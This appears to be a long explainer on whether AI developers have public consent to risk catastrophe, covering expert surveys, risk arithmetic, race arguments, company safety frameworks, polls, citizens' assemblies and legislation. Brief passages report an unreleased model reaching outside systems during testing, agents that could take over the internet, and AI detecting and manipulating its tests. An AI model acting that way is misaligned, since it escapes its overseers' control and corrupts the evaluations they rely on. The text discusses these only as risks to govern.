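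The researchers counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina would have passed the financial threshold, so these figures are not estimates of the chance of mass death. The 95 per cent confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9 to 26.4 per cent, describes how precisely the researchers measured the panel's average opinion, and the whole panel could be wrong. They state that their figures summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies. The study is good evidence that many informed people take the danger seriously, but it doesn't support any particular estimate of the chance of extinction.

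Some critics think that AI executives' warnings of catastrophe serve their companies. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, calls them a convenient way to avoid dealing with known harms. She notes that the warnings came just as opposition to data centres and AI in classrooms was growing. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* describes such warnings as "politics masked as predictions", because the loudest come from the people building the systems.

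This is a good reason to treat an executive's figure with caution, but a company can profit from a warning that is also true. Self-interest is also a poor explanation of Coxon's warning. He told Axios' *Scoop* that he had left Anthropic two months before he would have received any of his shares. He said he had not seen the company compromise on safety, but feared what racing would force it to do later. The harms do not compete in the way Lennard suggests, either. A government can regulate both data centres and dangerous models, although politicians have limited attention and may use one as an excuse to neglect the other.

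The computer scientist Cal Newport objects on technical grounds in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, because their abilities are too uneven. He thinks the real danger is narrower and comes from agents that companies equip with hacking tools, strip of safeguards and leave to run for days without supervision. This is also a forecast, and it could be wrong, since recent progress has been fast. But if he is right, the first premise is much weaker, because such agents could do enormous damage without coming close to killing everyone.

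Newport is nevertheless furious with the companies, and his anger is consistent with his doubts. The man who fired a revolver at his sleeping housemate did wrong given what he knew, even though the chamber turned out to be empty. Similarly, a developer who sincerely believes that his work has a 1 in 10 chance of killing everyone can't defend himself by saying that sceptics think he is wrong. He has to justify doing the work given the risk he believes it carries. A government, however, should not ban a technology just because its makers are frightened of it, though their fear is a strong reason to investigate.

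### A volunteer's risk and everyone's risk

A competent adult may accept a 1 in 10 chance of death. Spaceflight Now gives roughly that figure for Apollo, whose astronauts volunteered and knew their spacecraft well. A 1 in 10 chance of killing everyone means 0.3 expected deaths for a crew of three and 800 million for a world of 8 billion people.

American launch rules allow no more than 0.0001 expected casualties among the public per launch. Even a small chance of killing everyone exceeds that limit by a huge margin:

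| Chance of killing everyone | Expected deaths | Multiple of the launch limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 800 million | 8 trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 80 billion |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 80 million |

To meet the launch limit, the chance would have to be no more than 1 in 80 trillion.

This doesn't prove that exceeding the limit is always wrong. Regulators set the limit for a single flight, while Hubinger was estimating the result of a decade's work by a whole industry. A limit of 1 in 80 trillion would be absurd in ordinary life. Häggström points out that even crossing a street has a tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War. He is wary of multiplying tiny probabilities by vast harms, since far-fetched possibilities can then dominate every decision. He therefore declines to condemn a one in a million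 risk solely because it implies 8,000 expected deaths.

A 1 in 10 risk is not minute, though, and it is fairer to compare the risks to one person over the same ten years. Over that period, the British regulator's limit for the public and the American limit at a busy launch site both come to about 1 in 1,000, and Hubinger's estimate is more than 100 times as high.

The argument therefore doesn't depend on his estimate being right. If he has overestimated the danger a hundredfold, each person still faces about as much risk as regulators will tolerate from an industrial hazard, and an accident would kill everybody at once. To reject the argument by disputing the odds, a critic needs good grounds for putting the risk well below 1 in 1,000 over the decade.

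The second premise has a different weakness, the word "consent". If it means each person's informed consent, Hansson's objection about vetoes applies. Häggström accepts that objection and compares AI with geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate, which raises the same difficulty. But he thinks companies still need democratically legitimate consent from the population as a whole.

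This version of the premise is more defensible because it requires only collective authorisation. It also weakens the comparison with the taxi, because each family member in the back can reasonably expect to be able to stop the driver.

### Whether anyone has agreed

Torres argues in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* that AI companies are building a technology they call unprecedentedly powerful "without the permission or consent of the people". Altman said in 2016 that OpenAI was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board. Torres notes that this never happened and that OpenAI's directors are mostly business executives.

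Torres also imagines the chief executive of McDonald's announcing a 25 per cent chance that everyone who ate the company's burgers in the next year would die. The authorities would rush to stop him, yet AI executives have made more alarming statements about their own products and carried on. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because AI might cure diseases, while a lethal burger offers nothing that a safe one doesn't. But it does show how odd it is to let the seller make such a decision. Customers could avoid the risk by not eating the burgers, an option the public does not have with AI.

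Using a chatbot no more authorises a company to build a superintelligence than buying a pesticide authorises a leak from the factory. This counts against the reply that more than a billion people use AI and so have accepted it. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quotes Amodei as saying of AI's risks, "For too long the industry lied". If he is right, users have not been well informed either.

Another reply is that elected governments have agreed on the public's behalf. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that the leading companies have advanced with the White House's blessing because the White House does not want America to lose its lead over China. The government can also stop a model, as it did in June 2026 when it used national security powers to force Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline worldwide, The Next Web reports. If the government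 can intervene and usually doesn't, it seems to have given its permission.

This reply has some force, since voters chose the government and can replace it. But an emergency power to withdraw a model is not a procedure for deciding whether a risk is worth taking. Amodei was still asking for a regular procedure that month, when he proposed in Good Morning America's *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI* (2026) that the government have a narrow power to block the release of unsafe technology. According to Rogelberg's *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (2026), he has also said that AI's future should depend less on the heads of a few big companies, himself included. Häggström thinks real democratic consent would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, and he wrote in 2025 that neither condition held. Even an American election that met both conditions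 would leave out about 96 per cent of the people exposed to the risk.

The people building frontier AI come closest to having given informed consent to its risks. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote after Coxon's resignation that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". These employees know more about the danger than almost anyone, and they can resign.

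AI developers who accept a risk to themselves may not impose it on others, because each person can waive only their own claim against being endangered. The driver in Häggström's taxi example would be in the car when it jumped, but he would still need the family's consent.

The employees are also a poor guide to what other people would accept. In September Anthropic was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so many of its staff stood to become rich. They also chose the work, and many believe in it. A farmer in Bolivia faces the same chance of dying but owns no shares. Coxon gave up the money and the job, but he is as exposed to the risk now as he was when he worked there.

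Saeri and colleagues found a similar mismatch. Their experts judged AI users and the general public to be among the most vulnerable to AI's risks, but assigned developers and governments most of the responsibility for dealing with those risks. The researchers call this a form of moral hazard, because the people who decide how much care to take don't bear most of the harm.

### The lives that delay could cost

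Developers might not need consent if they had a strong enough justification, and the most serious candidate is the number of people AI could save. At the start of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI can bring such cures forward, every year of delay means more deaths, and the people who die did not consent to the delay either.

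The philosopher Nick Bostrom develops this case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a 2026 paper that considers only the interests of people now alive. He argues that high risks can be worth accepting because everyone alive will die of something without superintelligence, and he compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

Suppose someone expects to live another 40 years, and that superintelligence would either kill her at once or extend this to 80 years. If the risk of death is 1 in 10, her expected remaining life with superintelligence is 0.9 × 80 = 72 years, compared with 40 without it. Her life expectancy would increase at any risk below 50 per cent. At a 1 in 10 risk, an extension of only five years would be enough to increase it.

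But instead of building superintelligence now or never, developers could build it later, when they might know how to make it safer. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 per cent of the world's population. If AI would prevent all of these deaths, a year's delay would lead to 60 million deaths. The delay would still save lives on balance if it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. Reducing it from 10 per cent to 9, for instance, would save 80 million lives on average. Since no technology would prevent every death as soon as it arrived, a smaller reduction would be enough. Bostrom himself thinks it would often be best to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

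So the dispute is largely about how much a year's delay would improve safety. If alignment researchers made no progress without more powerful models to study, people would die because of the delay and safety would not improve. Nolan reports that both companies hope powerful models will help to make later ones safe. That is a reason not to stop altogether, but a weaker reason to go at full speed, because researchers need time to study each model before the next one arrives.

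The comparison with surgery also raises the issue of consent, because a surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if the operation would probably lengthen her life. People also differ in how much they could gain or lose. A man of 80 with untreatable cancer has little to lose and might gain decades, while a healthy woman of 20 already has a long life ahead of her. In a hospital, each could decide whether to have the operation, but a company that builds superintelligence makes the choice for both of them.

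Newport doubts that the benefits of AI require the most dangerous work. He argues that most of what people want from AI doesn't depend on unsupervised agents with hacking tools, and that OpenAI and Anthropic could drop these agents with almost no effect on their expected revenue. He is probably right about today's uses, but it is much less clear that AI could help cure most major diseases without such agents.

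### Whether anyone consented to a world without AI

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, has said he would accept at most a 2 per cent chance of extinction from continued AI development. According to Häggström, Aaronson reasons that many other things threaten to wipe out humanity and that AI might save it from them. Nobody consented to nuclear weapons, new pandemics or cancer, so it seems arbitrary to demand consent only for the technology that might protect people from the rest.

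The objection succeeds against anyone who thinks a lack of consent settles the matter, because every option, as with spent nuclear fuel, exposes people to some danger they never agreed to. But it matters who creates the danger. A company that declines to build superintelligence may fail to help people with cancer, but it did not cause their disease. Most people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them, and they would not let a doctor test a lethal drug on strangers because it might cure others. Delay also lets people decide later, which extinction would make impossible.

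Aaronson's 2 per cent covers the whole development of AI. Häggström warns against applying a figure like that separately to each new model. If every release had a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Several companies now release models every few months, so a risk that sounds tolerable for a single model could soon add up to a very large risk.

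### The claim that someone worse would build it

Coxon described Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would act as responsibly. They reason that if superintelligence is coming anyway, the world is safer with careful people leading its development.

A careful company may argue that if it doesn't build a dangerous AI system, a careless company will. This could be a good justification, but only if the careful company displaces the careless one. Suppose the careful company's system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and the careless company's has a 20 per cent chance. If the careful company's success makes its rival stop, the risk falls from 20 per cent to 10. If both go ahead and the dangers are independent, the risk rises to 28 per cent, and it could be higher still if competition makes both companies hurry.

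According to Häggström, DeepMind set out to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit, OpenAI's founders started their company partly because they distrusted DeepMind, and distrust of OpenAI then led to both Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. Each new company could say it was more trustworthy than the one before, but it also added to the competition. Häggström accepts that fear of rivals explains the companies' behavior but denies that it excuses them.

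A race to build a technology can also continue after the reason for it is gone. The scientists of the Manhattan Project built the first atomic bomb largely because they feared Germany would get one first. Some of them had wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three physicists studied this possibility and thought it very unlikely, but their report, dated 1946, still called further work "highly desirable". The first test went ahead in July 1945, although Germany had already surrendered.

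The fear of China is harder to dismiss, because American companies can't bind Chinese ones by agreeing among themselves. According to a report quoted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), Anthropic has said that a pause by one lab alone "would change who the front-runner is". That is probably true. Häggström replies that China's leaders are unlikely to be any keener than America's to destroy the world, which suggests that a deal is possible but not that anyone will reach it. Coxon thought that "excessive paranoia" about China and OpenAI sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead.

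At most, then, the rival argument justifies keeping up with competitors, not speeding up the race or skipping precautions that a company could take without falling behind. A company that relies on the argument ought to support rules that would slow both it and its rivals.

### Amodei's call for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called for such rules. He wrote that he had become convinced that "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." The speed of AI progress since the summer and the break-in at Hugging Face had alarmed him. He warns in Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

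Altman and Musk quickly agreed with him. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) records that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

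In calling for a slowdown, Amodei concedes much of the argument. He accepts that the companies have not been allowing enough time to prevent the risks, and he describes building AI too fast as "reckless". He also expects progress to "still seem fast" after a slowdown, so he can't think that a short delay would lose most of the benefits. Once the largest American labs all say they want to slow down, none can easily defend its present speed by pointing to the other three.

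He does not concede that the public has to agree. He still thinks that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. He wants companies and democratic governments to set the pace and then to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The only major step Anthropic promised to take on its own was to give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, so that the evaluators could check its safety procedures and report incidents. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. This access would help outsiders find out what the risks are, but it would not let them refuse any.

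The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Rules that slow everyone can benefit the leading companies, which is a reason for someone else to write them.

The companies also kept building. OpenAI told reporters in early September that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, then its most capable public model. A binding slowdown would require rival companies and several governments to accept the same limits at the same time, and Scientific American points out that no treaty obliges them to. Huamani and Chan list President Trump's opposition among the other obstacles.

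Amodei has since proposed legislation in a second essay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the proposals as risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a general slowing of the frontier, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better versions of themselves. If Congress voted on a law like this, elected representatives would decide how much risk to allow, which would come closer to collective authorisation than anything the companies have had so far. People in other countries would face the same risk without a vote on it.

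## How public approval of AI risk could be given, and what surveys show

The companies that build frontier AI mostly decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. No vote or survey could supply each person's informed consent, but some ways of involving the public would come closer to it than others. Four questions, drawn from what consent gives a patient, help to compare them:

- Do people have good information about the danger, including how uncertain the estimates are?
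- If they refuse, does the project stop?
- Does the procedure cover the people exposed to the risk?
- Can they withdraw their approval later?

### Rules that companies write for themselves

The largest developers publish safety frameworks in which they name dangerous abilities and promise stronger precautions once a model has them. One threshold in the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 is the ability to give someone with basic technical training significant help in making and using chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could open up entirely new routes, and needs safeguards during development as well. The third version of Google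 DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, sets similar "critical capability levels".

Company insiders decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and what to do about it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision. If their case depends heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds little to the danger from rivals' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. The Trust's members have no financial stake in the company and help choose its directors. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff, but its leadership makes the final decision, according to AINews. Google DeepMind relies on internal councils.

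Insiders can also change the thresholds. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some changes strengthened outside scrutiny, such as one in April that let the trust request an external review. In 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*).

Anthropic's February rewrite was more controversial. The company had promised to pause development if it could not put adequate precautions in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and no longer commits Anthropic to meeting the industry-wide standard alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others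 carry on, the least careful will set the pace. Many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's argument may be right, but the public had no say in either the promise or its withdrawal.

Outside experts can object, but Anthropic can go ahead anyway. Its policy requires an external review if the trust asks for one, or if a risk report covers a model above the company's threshold for automating AI research and the report's public version leaves out important information. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They publish their disagreements, though a review the trust requests may be private.

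Companies do sometimes hold back. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company also began rewriting its safety framework because its Astra model was close to the Critical threshold for hacking. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had crossed that threshold and that the company would release it with stronger safeguards.

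In November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. It based this on models it expected to build, not those it had, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up, as *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports. These decisions suggest that the companies take the danger seriously, but each company chose when to pause and can choose when to resume.

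The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, leaves this arrangement in place. It calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and President Trump said that AI companies should police themselves.

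The public has less choice about facing AI risk than investors have about buying shares in an AI company. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Someone who reads the warning can decline to buy the shares but will still face the risk.

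### Putting a number on tolerable risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe risks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post about the 2025 version, objects that the framework doesn't specify how confident the company must be that its safeguards work, and so isn't much of a commitment.

A numerical threshold would be more definite. For instance, a legislature might allow no more than a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that a model helps someone kill a million people. The developer could estimate the chance with a fault tree, as NASA does for its spacecraft.

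Suppose this could happen in only one way. The developer estimates a 1 in 10 chance that someone makes a serious attempt in a given year, a 1 in 100 chance that the safeguards fail to stop the model from helping, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the attack then succeeds. The product is 1 in a million, a tenth of the limit. A sceptic might put the second figure at 1 in 5 and the third at 1 in 100, which gives 1 in 5,000, or 20 times the limit. There is no record of such attacks to show which estimate is right, and attackers would change their methods as the safeguards improved.

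It is also hard to measure how likely a model is to cause harm on its own initiative. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model attempts sabotage in fewer than one in a million tasks, testers would need about 3 million independent tests without any attempts. Even then, the result would be useful only if the model behaved the same way in tests as in real use, and Anthropic warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. Headings in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describe risks in words such as "low" and "very unlikely", which one reader might take to mean 1 in 20 and another 1 in 10,000.

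A numerical limit would still be useful because it separates two questions that company frameworks combine. Experts are better placed to estimate how large a risk is, but they have no special authority over how much risk other people should bear. A regulator could ask developers for a range of estimates and compare the highest credible one with the limit, which would give companies a reason to reduce the uncertainty. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that nobody can reduce AI's risks to zero, but that with the right choices "we can make them very small", and the public could reasonably ask him how small he means.

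### What "strong public buy-in" could mean

The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. More than 100,000 people have signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

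The statement would reverse what happens when the public is silent. At present a developer can go ahead unless a government stops it, whereas a prohibition would stay in place.

The statement doesn't explain how to measure buy-in, or which public has to give it. A favourable opinion poll would be weak evidence, because people can answer one without knowing much about the subject or expecting their answer to have any effect. A referendum would be better, but the close vote in South Bruce shows that a valid majority can be narrow. If only Americans voted, most of the people at risk would have no say, but if every country had to agree, any one government could keep the ban in place for everyone.

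Under one demanding interpretation of public approval, voters would decide after scientists had published their evidence, approval would require well over half the votes in many countries, and it would expire unless voters renewed it. This would still not be unanimous consent. It also matters that the vote comes after the evidence. Someone who opposes superintelligence today because nobody knows how to control it might change their mind if scientists learned how, so current polls can't show whether the public would eventually agree.

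### What surveys have found

Several large surveys in 2025 asked people about AI. The Future of Life Institute ran one shortly before it published its statement. Gallup, a polling company, worked on another with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group. The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation, surveyed the United States and also 25 countries.

| Survey | Sample | Choice offered | Result |
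| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults | Whether and when to develop superhuman AI | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |
| Gallup | 3,128 US adults | Keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development is slower, or develop as quickly as possible with fewer rules | 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed |
| Pew, United States | 5,023 US adults | More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited |
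| Pew, 25 countries | About 28,000 adults | The same | In the median country, 34% more concerned, 16% more excited |

These results are good evidence that most Americans want AI companies to be more cautious, but not that most want to stop AI. The institute's 64 per cent combines people who would accept superhuman AI after proof of safety with people who would never accept it, and only the first group could provide the buy-in that the statement requires. It is also easy to support the condition "proven safe" even though it may be impossible to meet. Gallup's question combined AI safety with data security, so some people may have chosen the rules mainly to protect their privacy.

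The wording of a question can affect how much support a poll finds. In 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI systems, the polling company YouGov asked about the pause in several ways and found between 58 and 61 per cent in favour. Rethink Priorities, a research group, used a more neutral wording and found 51 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against. The difference between the two organisations' results could decide a referendum. Mentioning China might change the answers again, because most of Gallup's respondents also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

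Opinion also varies between countries. In Pew's international survey, 50 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans. Whether most Americans accept or reject a risk is therefore poor evidence of what people exposed to it in other countries would choose.

None of the answers in the table gives a tolerable probability of catastrophe. Few people could say whether they would accept a risk of 1 in 10,000 but not 1 in 1,000, and those who could might be guessing. In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues made the question easier by asking people how many times safer an activity would need to be before its risk was acceptable. To ask this about AI, researchers would first have to tell respondents how dangerous it is now, and experts' estimates of that differ by a factor of at least ten.

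Even a perfectly worded survey would not obtain informed consent. A woman who tells Gallup that she favours faster AI development is giving her view of what the government should do, not authorising a company to endanger her, let alone her neighbour. She also cannot withdraw her answer later.

### Asking people to deliberate

Some organisations have given members of the public more time and a more direct connection to a decision. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group that works on public input into technology, recruited 1,000 Americans who matched the population by age, sex, income and region. It asked them what mattered most for keeping the public safe from AI's dangers (*Participatory AI Risk Prioritization*, 2023). Participants saw statements two at a time, chose the one they preferred, and could add their own. Of the 136 statements, 92 came from the organisers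 and 44 from participants.

Participants wrote all five of the highest-ranked statements. The top one warned against relying too heavily on something people do not understand, and the second called for sufficient regulation. The lowest-ranked statement proposed removing regulations and letting AI "run wild". As a group, statements about oversight and governance ranked above those about any particular type of risk.

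OpenAI had agreed to be a "committed audience", which meant joining a discussion with participants and responding to the findings. The organisers chose six volunteers for the discussion. In its response, OpenAI agreed that better tests of overreliance were needed and said it supported research in line with the recommendations, but it did not promise to follow them.

The exercise also left out the option of refusing AI. One participant wrote that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL". The organisers removed the statement before others could vote on it, because they could not act on it. This made sense for an exercise meant to help OpenAI decide which risks to test for, but it means that the results cannot show whether people wanted the technology in the first place.

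Anthropic went a little further in 2023, when it worked with the same organisation to have about 1,000 Americans suggest and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic decided how much influence the results would have. It trained an experimental model on them and later added one of the ideas, about respecting disability rights, to the principles for its commercial models.

Citizens' assemblies give people more time to learn. Organisers usually choose members by lottery and adjust the selection to reflect the population. The members usually question experts over several weekends, then make recommendations. In 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union, Belgium held a panel on AI with 60 randomly selected residents. The panel advised politicians, who did not have to follow its advice.

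A citizens' assembly can lead to a binding decision if the government then puts its proposal to a vote. Ireland asked 99 randomly chosen citizens to consider its constitutional ban on abortion, among other subjects. They recommended changing the law in 2017, and about two-thirds of voters agreed in a referendum the following year. The assembly had no power to change the law itself, but it helped inform the voters who made the decision. A government could set a limit on AI risk in the same way, with an assembly proposing the limit and voters or a legislature adopting it.

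### Laws that disclose and laws that could forbid

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. Many of the law's provisions grew out of developers' voluntary frameworks. The law makes a company's promises enforceable, but the company still writes them and can change them if it publishes its reasons.

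The New York legislature's original RAISE Act would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped the ban and is much closer to California's law. It is due to take effect in January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has also passed a transparency law, and all three states' laws inform the public without letting it refuse a model.

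Amodei supported all three and now thinks they are not enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposes that qualified outsiders test the most powerful models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He compares this with how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft.

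OpenAI also uses the language of democracy. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for public institutions to evaluate models before release, and for governments and AI companies to set the pace of development together. Under both companies' plans, people would take part only through the governments they elect.

The White House has wavered on AI testing. In May 2026, newspapers reported that it might oversee tests before release. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute took this as recognition that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate" (Hardin 2026, *White House working group on AI*). By September, Trump was asking the companies to regulate themselves.

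International proposals would cover more of the people at risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that countries stop advancing dangerous AI capabilities until development can proceed without catastrophic risk, while keeping access to current, safe applications. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, would require developers who exceed certain limits to get authorisation from an international agency. Both proposals would give the power to refuse to governments, some of which do not answer to their own citizens.

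| Route | Information | Can the public refuse? | Who takes part? | Can the public revoke approval? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company frameworks | Published policies and redacted reports | No | Company insiders, with some outside reviewers | No |
| Surveys | Often very little | No | A sample, usually from one country | No |
| Citizens' assemblies | Good for members, less so for others | Only if a government agrees to be bound | A small sample | Only if a government agrees to be bound |
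| State disclosure laws | Frameworks and some incident reports | No | One state's voters, through legislators | They can change the law, but the law cannot recall a model |
| Proposed federal testing | Independent test results | Yes, through a regulator | One country's voters, through Congress | Yes, through a regulator |
| Proposed treaties | Depends on the terms | Yes, through governments | Member countries | Yes, through governments |

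Federal testing comes closest to what Eurajoki and Ignace had, because a refusal would stop a release. It would be better if the regulator applied a limit the public had helped set, and if each approval expired after a year or two. The developer would then have to ask again, so the public could withdraw its permission without organising a campaign.

This control would not work for some models. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, anyone can copy them, and no regulator can recover every copy. Approval for such a release is permanent in practice, so it should be harder to obtain. A regulator that checks models only before release would also have missed the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a test.

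### Ignorance and lost benefits

Many people who work on AI would object that the public knows too little to make these decisions. Voters might ban a safe model because of a frightening film, or approve a dangerous one because it is free. If they rejected a technology, they would also have less experience of it and so less chance to discover that they were wrong. Legislatures are also slow. Amodei points out that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI can change beyond recognition in that time.

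The public needs an honest account of the risk to decide how much danger it will accept. It doesn't need to understand how a model works, just as a patient can consent to an operation without knowing how to perform it. If people lack that account, the first remedy is to inform them, which is what an assembly is for. The companies' knowledge is limited too, and they admit that they cannot fully test their own models. They may know far more about AI than the public does, but they may be no better than anyone else at judging whether a farmer in Bolivia should bear a given risk for their sake.

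Slow voting is a bigger problem if voters must decide on every model than if they set the rules in advance. If a law required approval before release, a slow decision would delay the developer without exposing the public to the model's risks in the meantime. But the delay could also deprive people of large benefits, and a regulator blamed for accidents but not for missed cures would probably be too cautious. One solution is to require the regulator to publish an estimate of the benefits lost with each refusal and to reconsider by a fixed date.

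The worry about lost benefits is better founded, because public fear has held back useful technologies before. Golden rice, a crop genetically modified to provide vitamin A, took about two decades to win its first approval for commercial growing, partly because of opposition to genetically modified food. The children who might have benefited had no vote in the countries where much of that opposition began. If American voters turned down a model that could have helped to develop a malaria vaccine, families in Malawi would bear part of the loss without a say in the decision. The question of who takes part therefore applies to refusing a technology as well as to approving it.

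Limiting the veto to the most dangerous systems would reduce these losses. People could keep using existing chatbots and specialised medical software while a regulator withheld approval from a model with a serious chance of causing a catastrophe. A mistaken refusal could still lead to many deaths, but voters could reverse it the following year, when they would know more about the risk.
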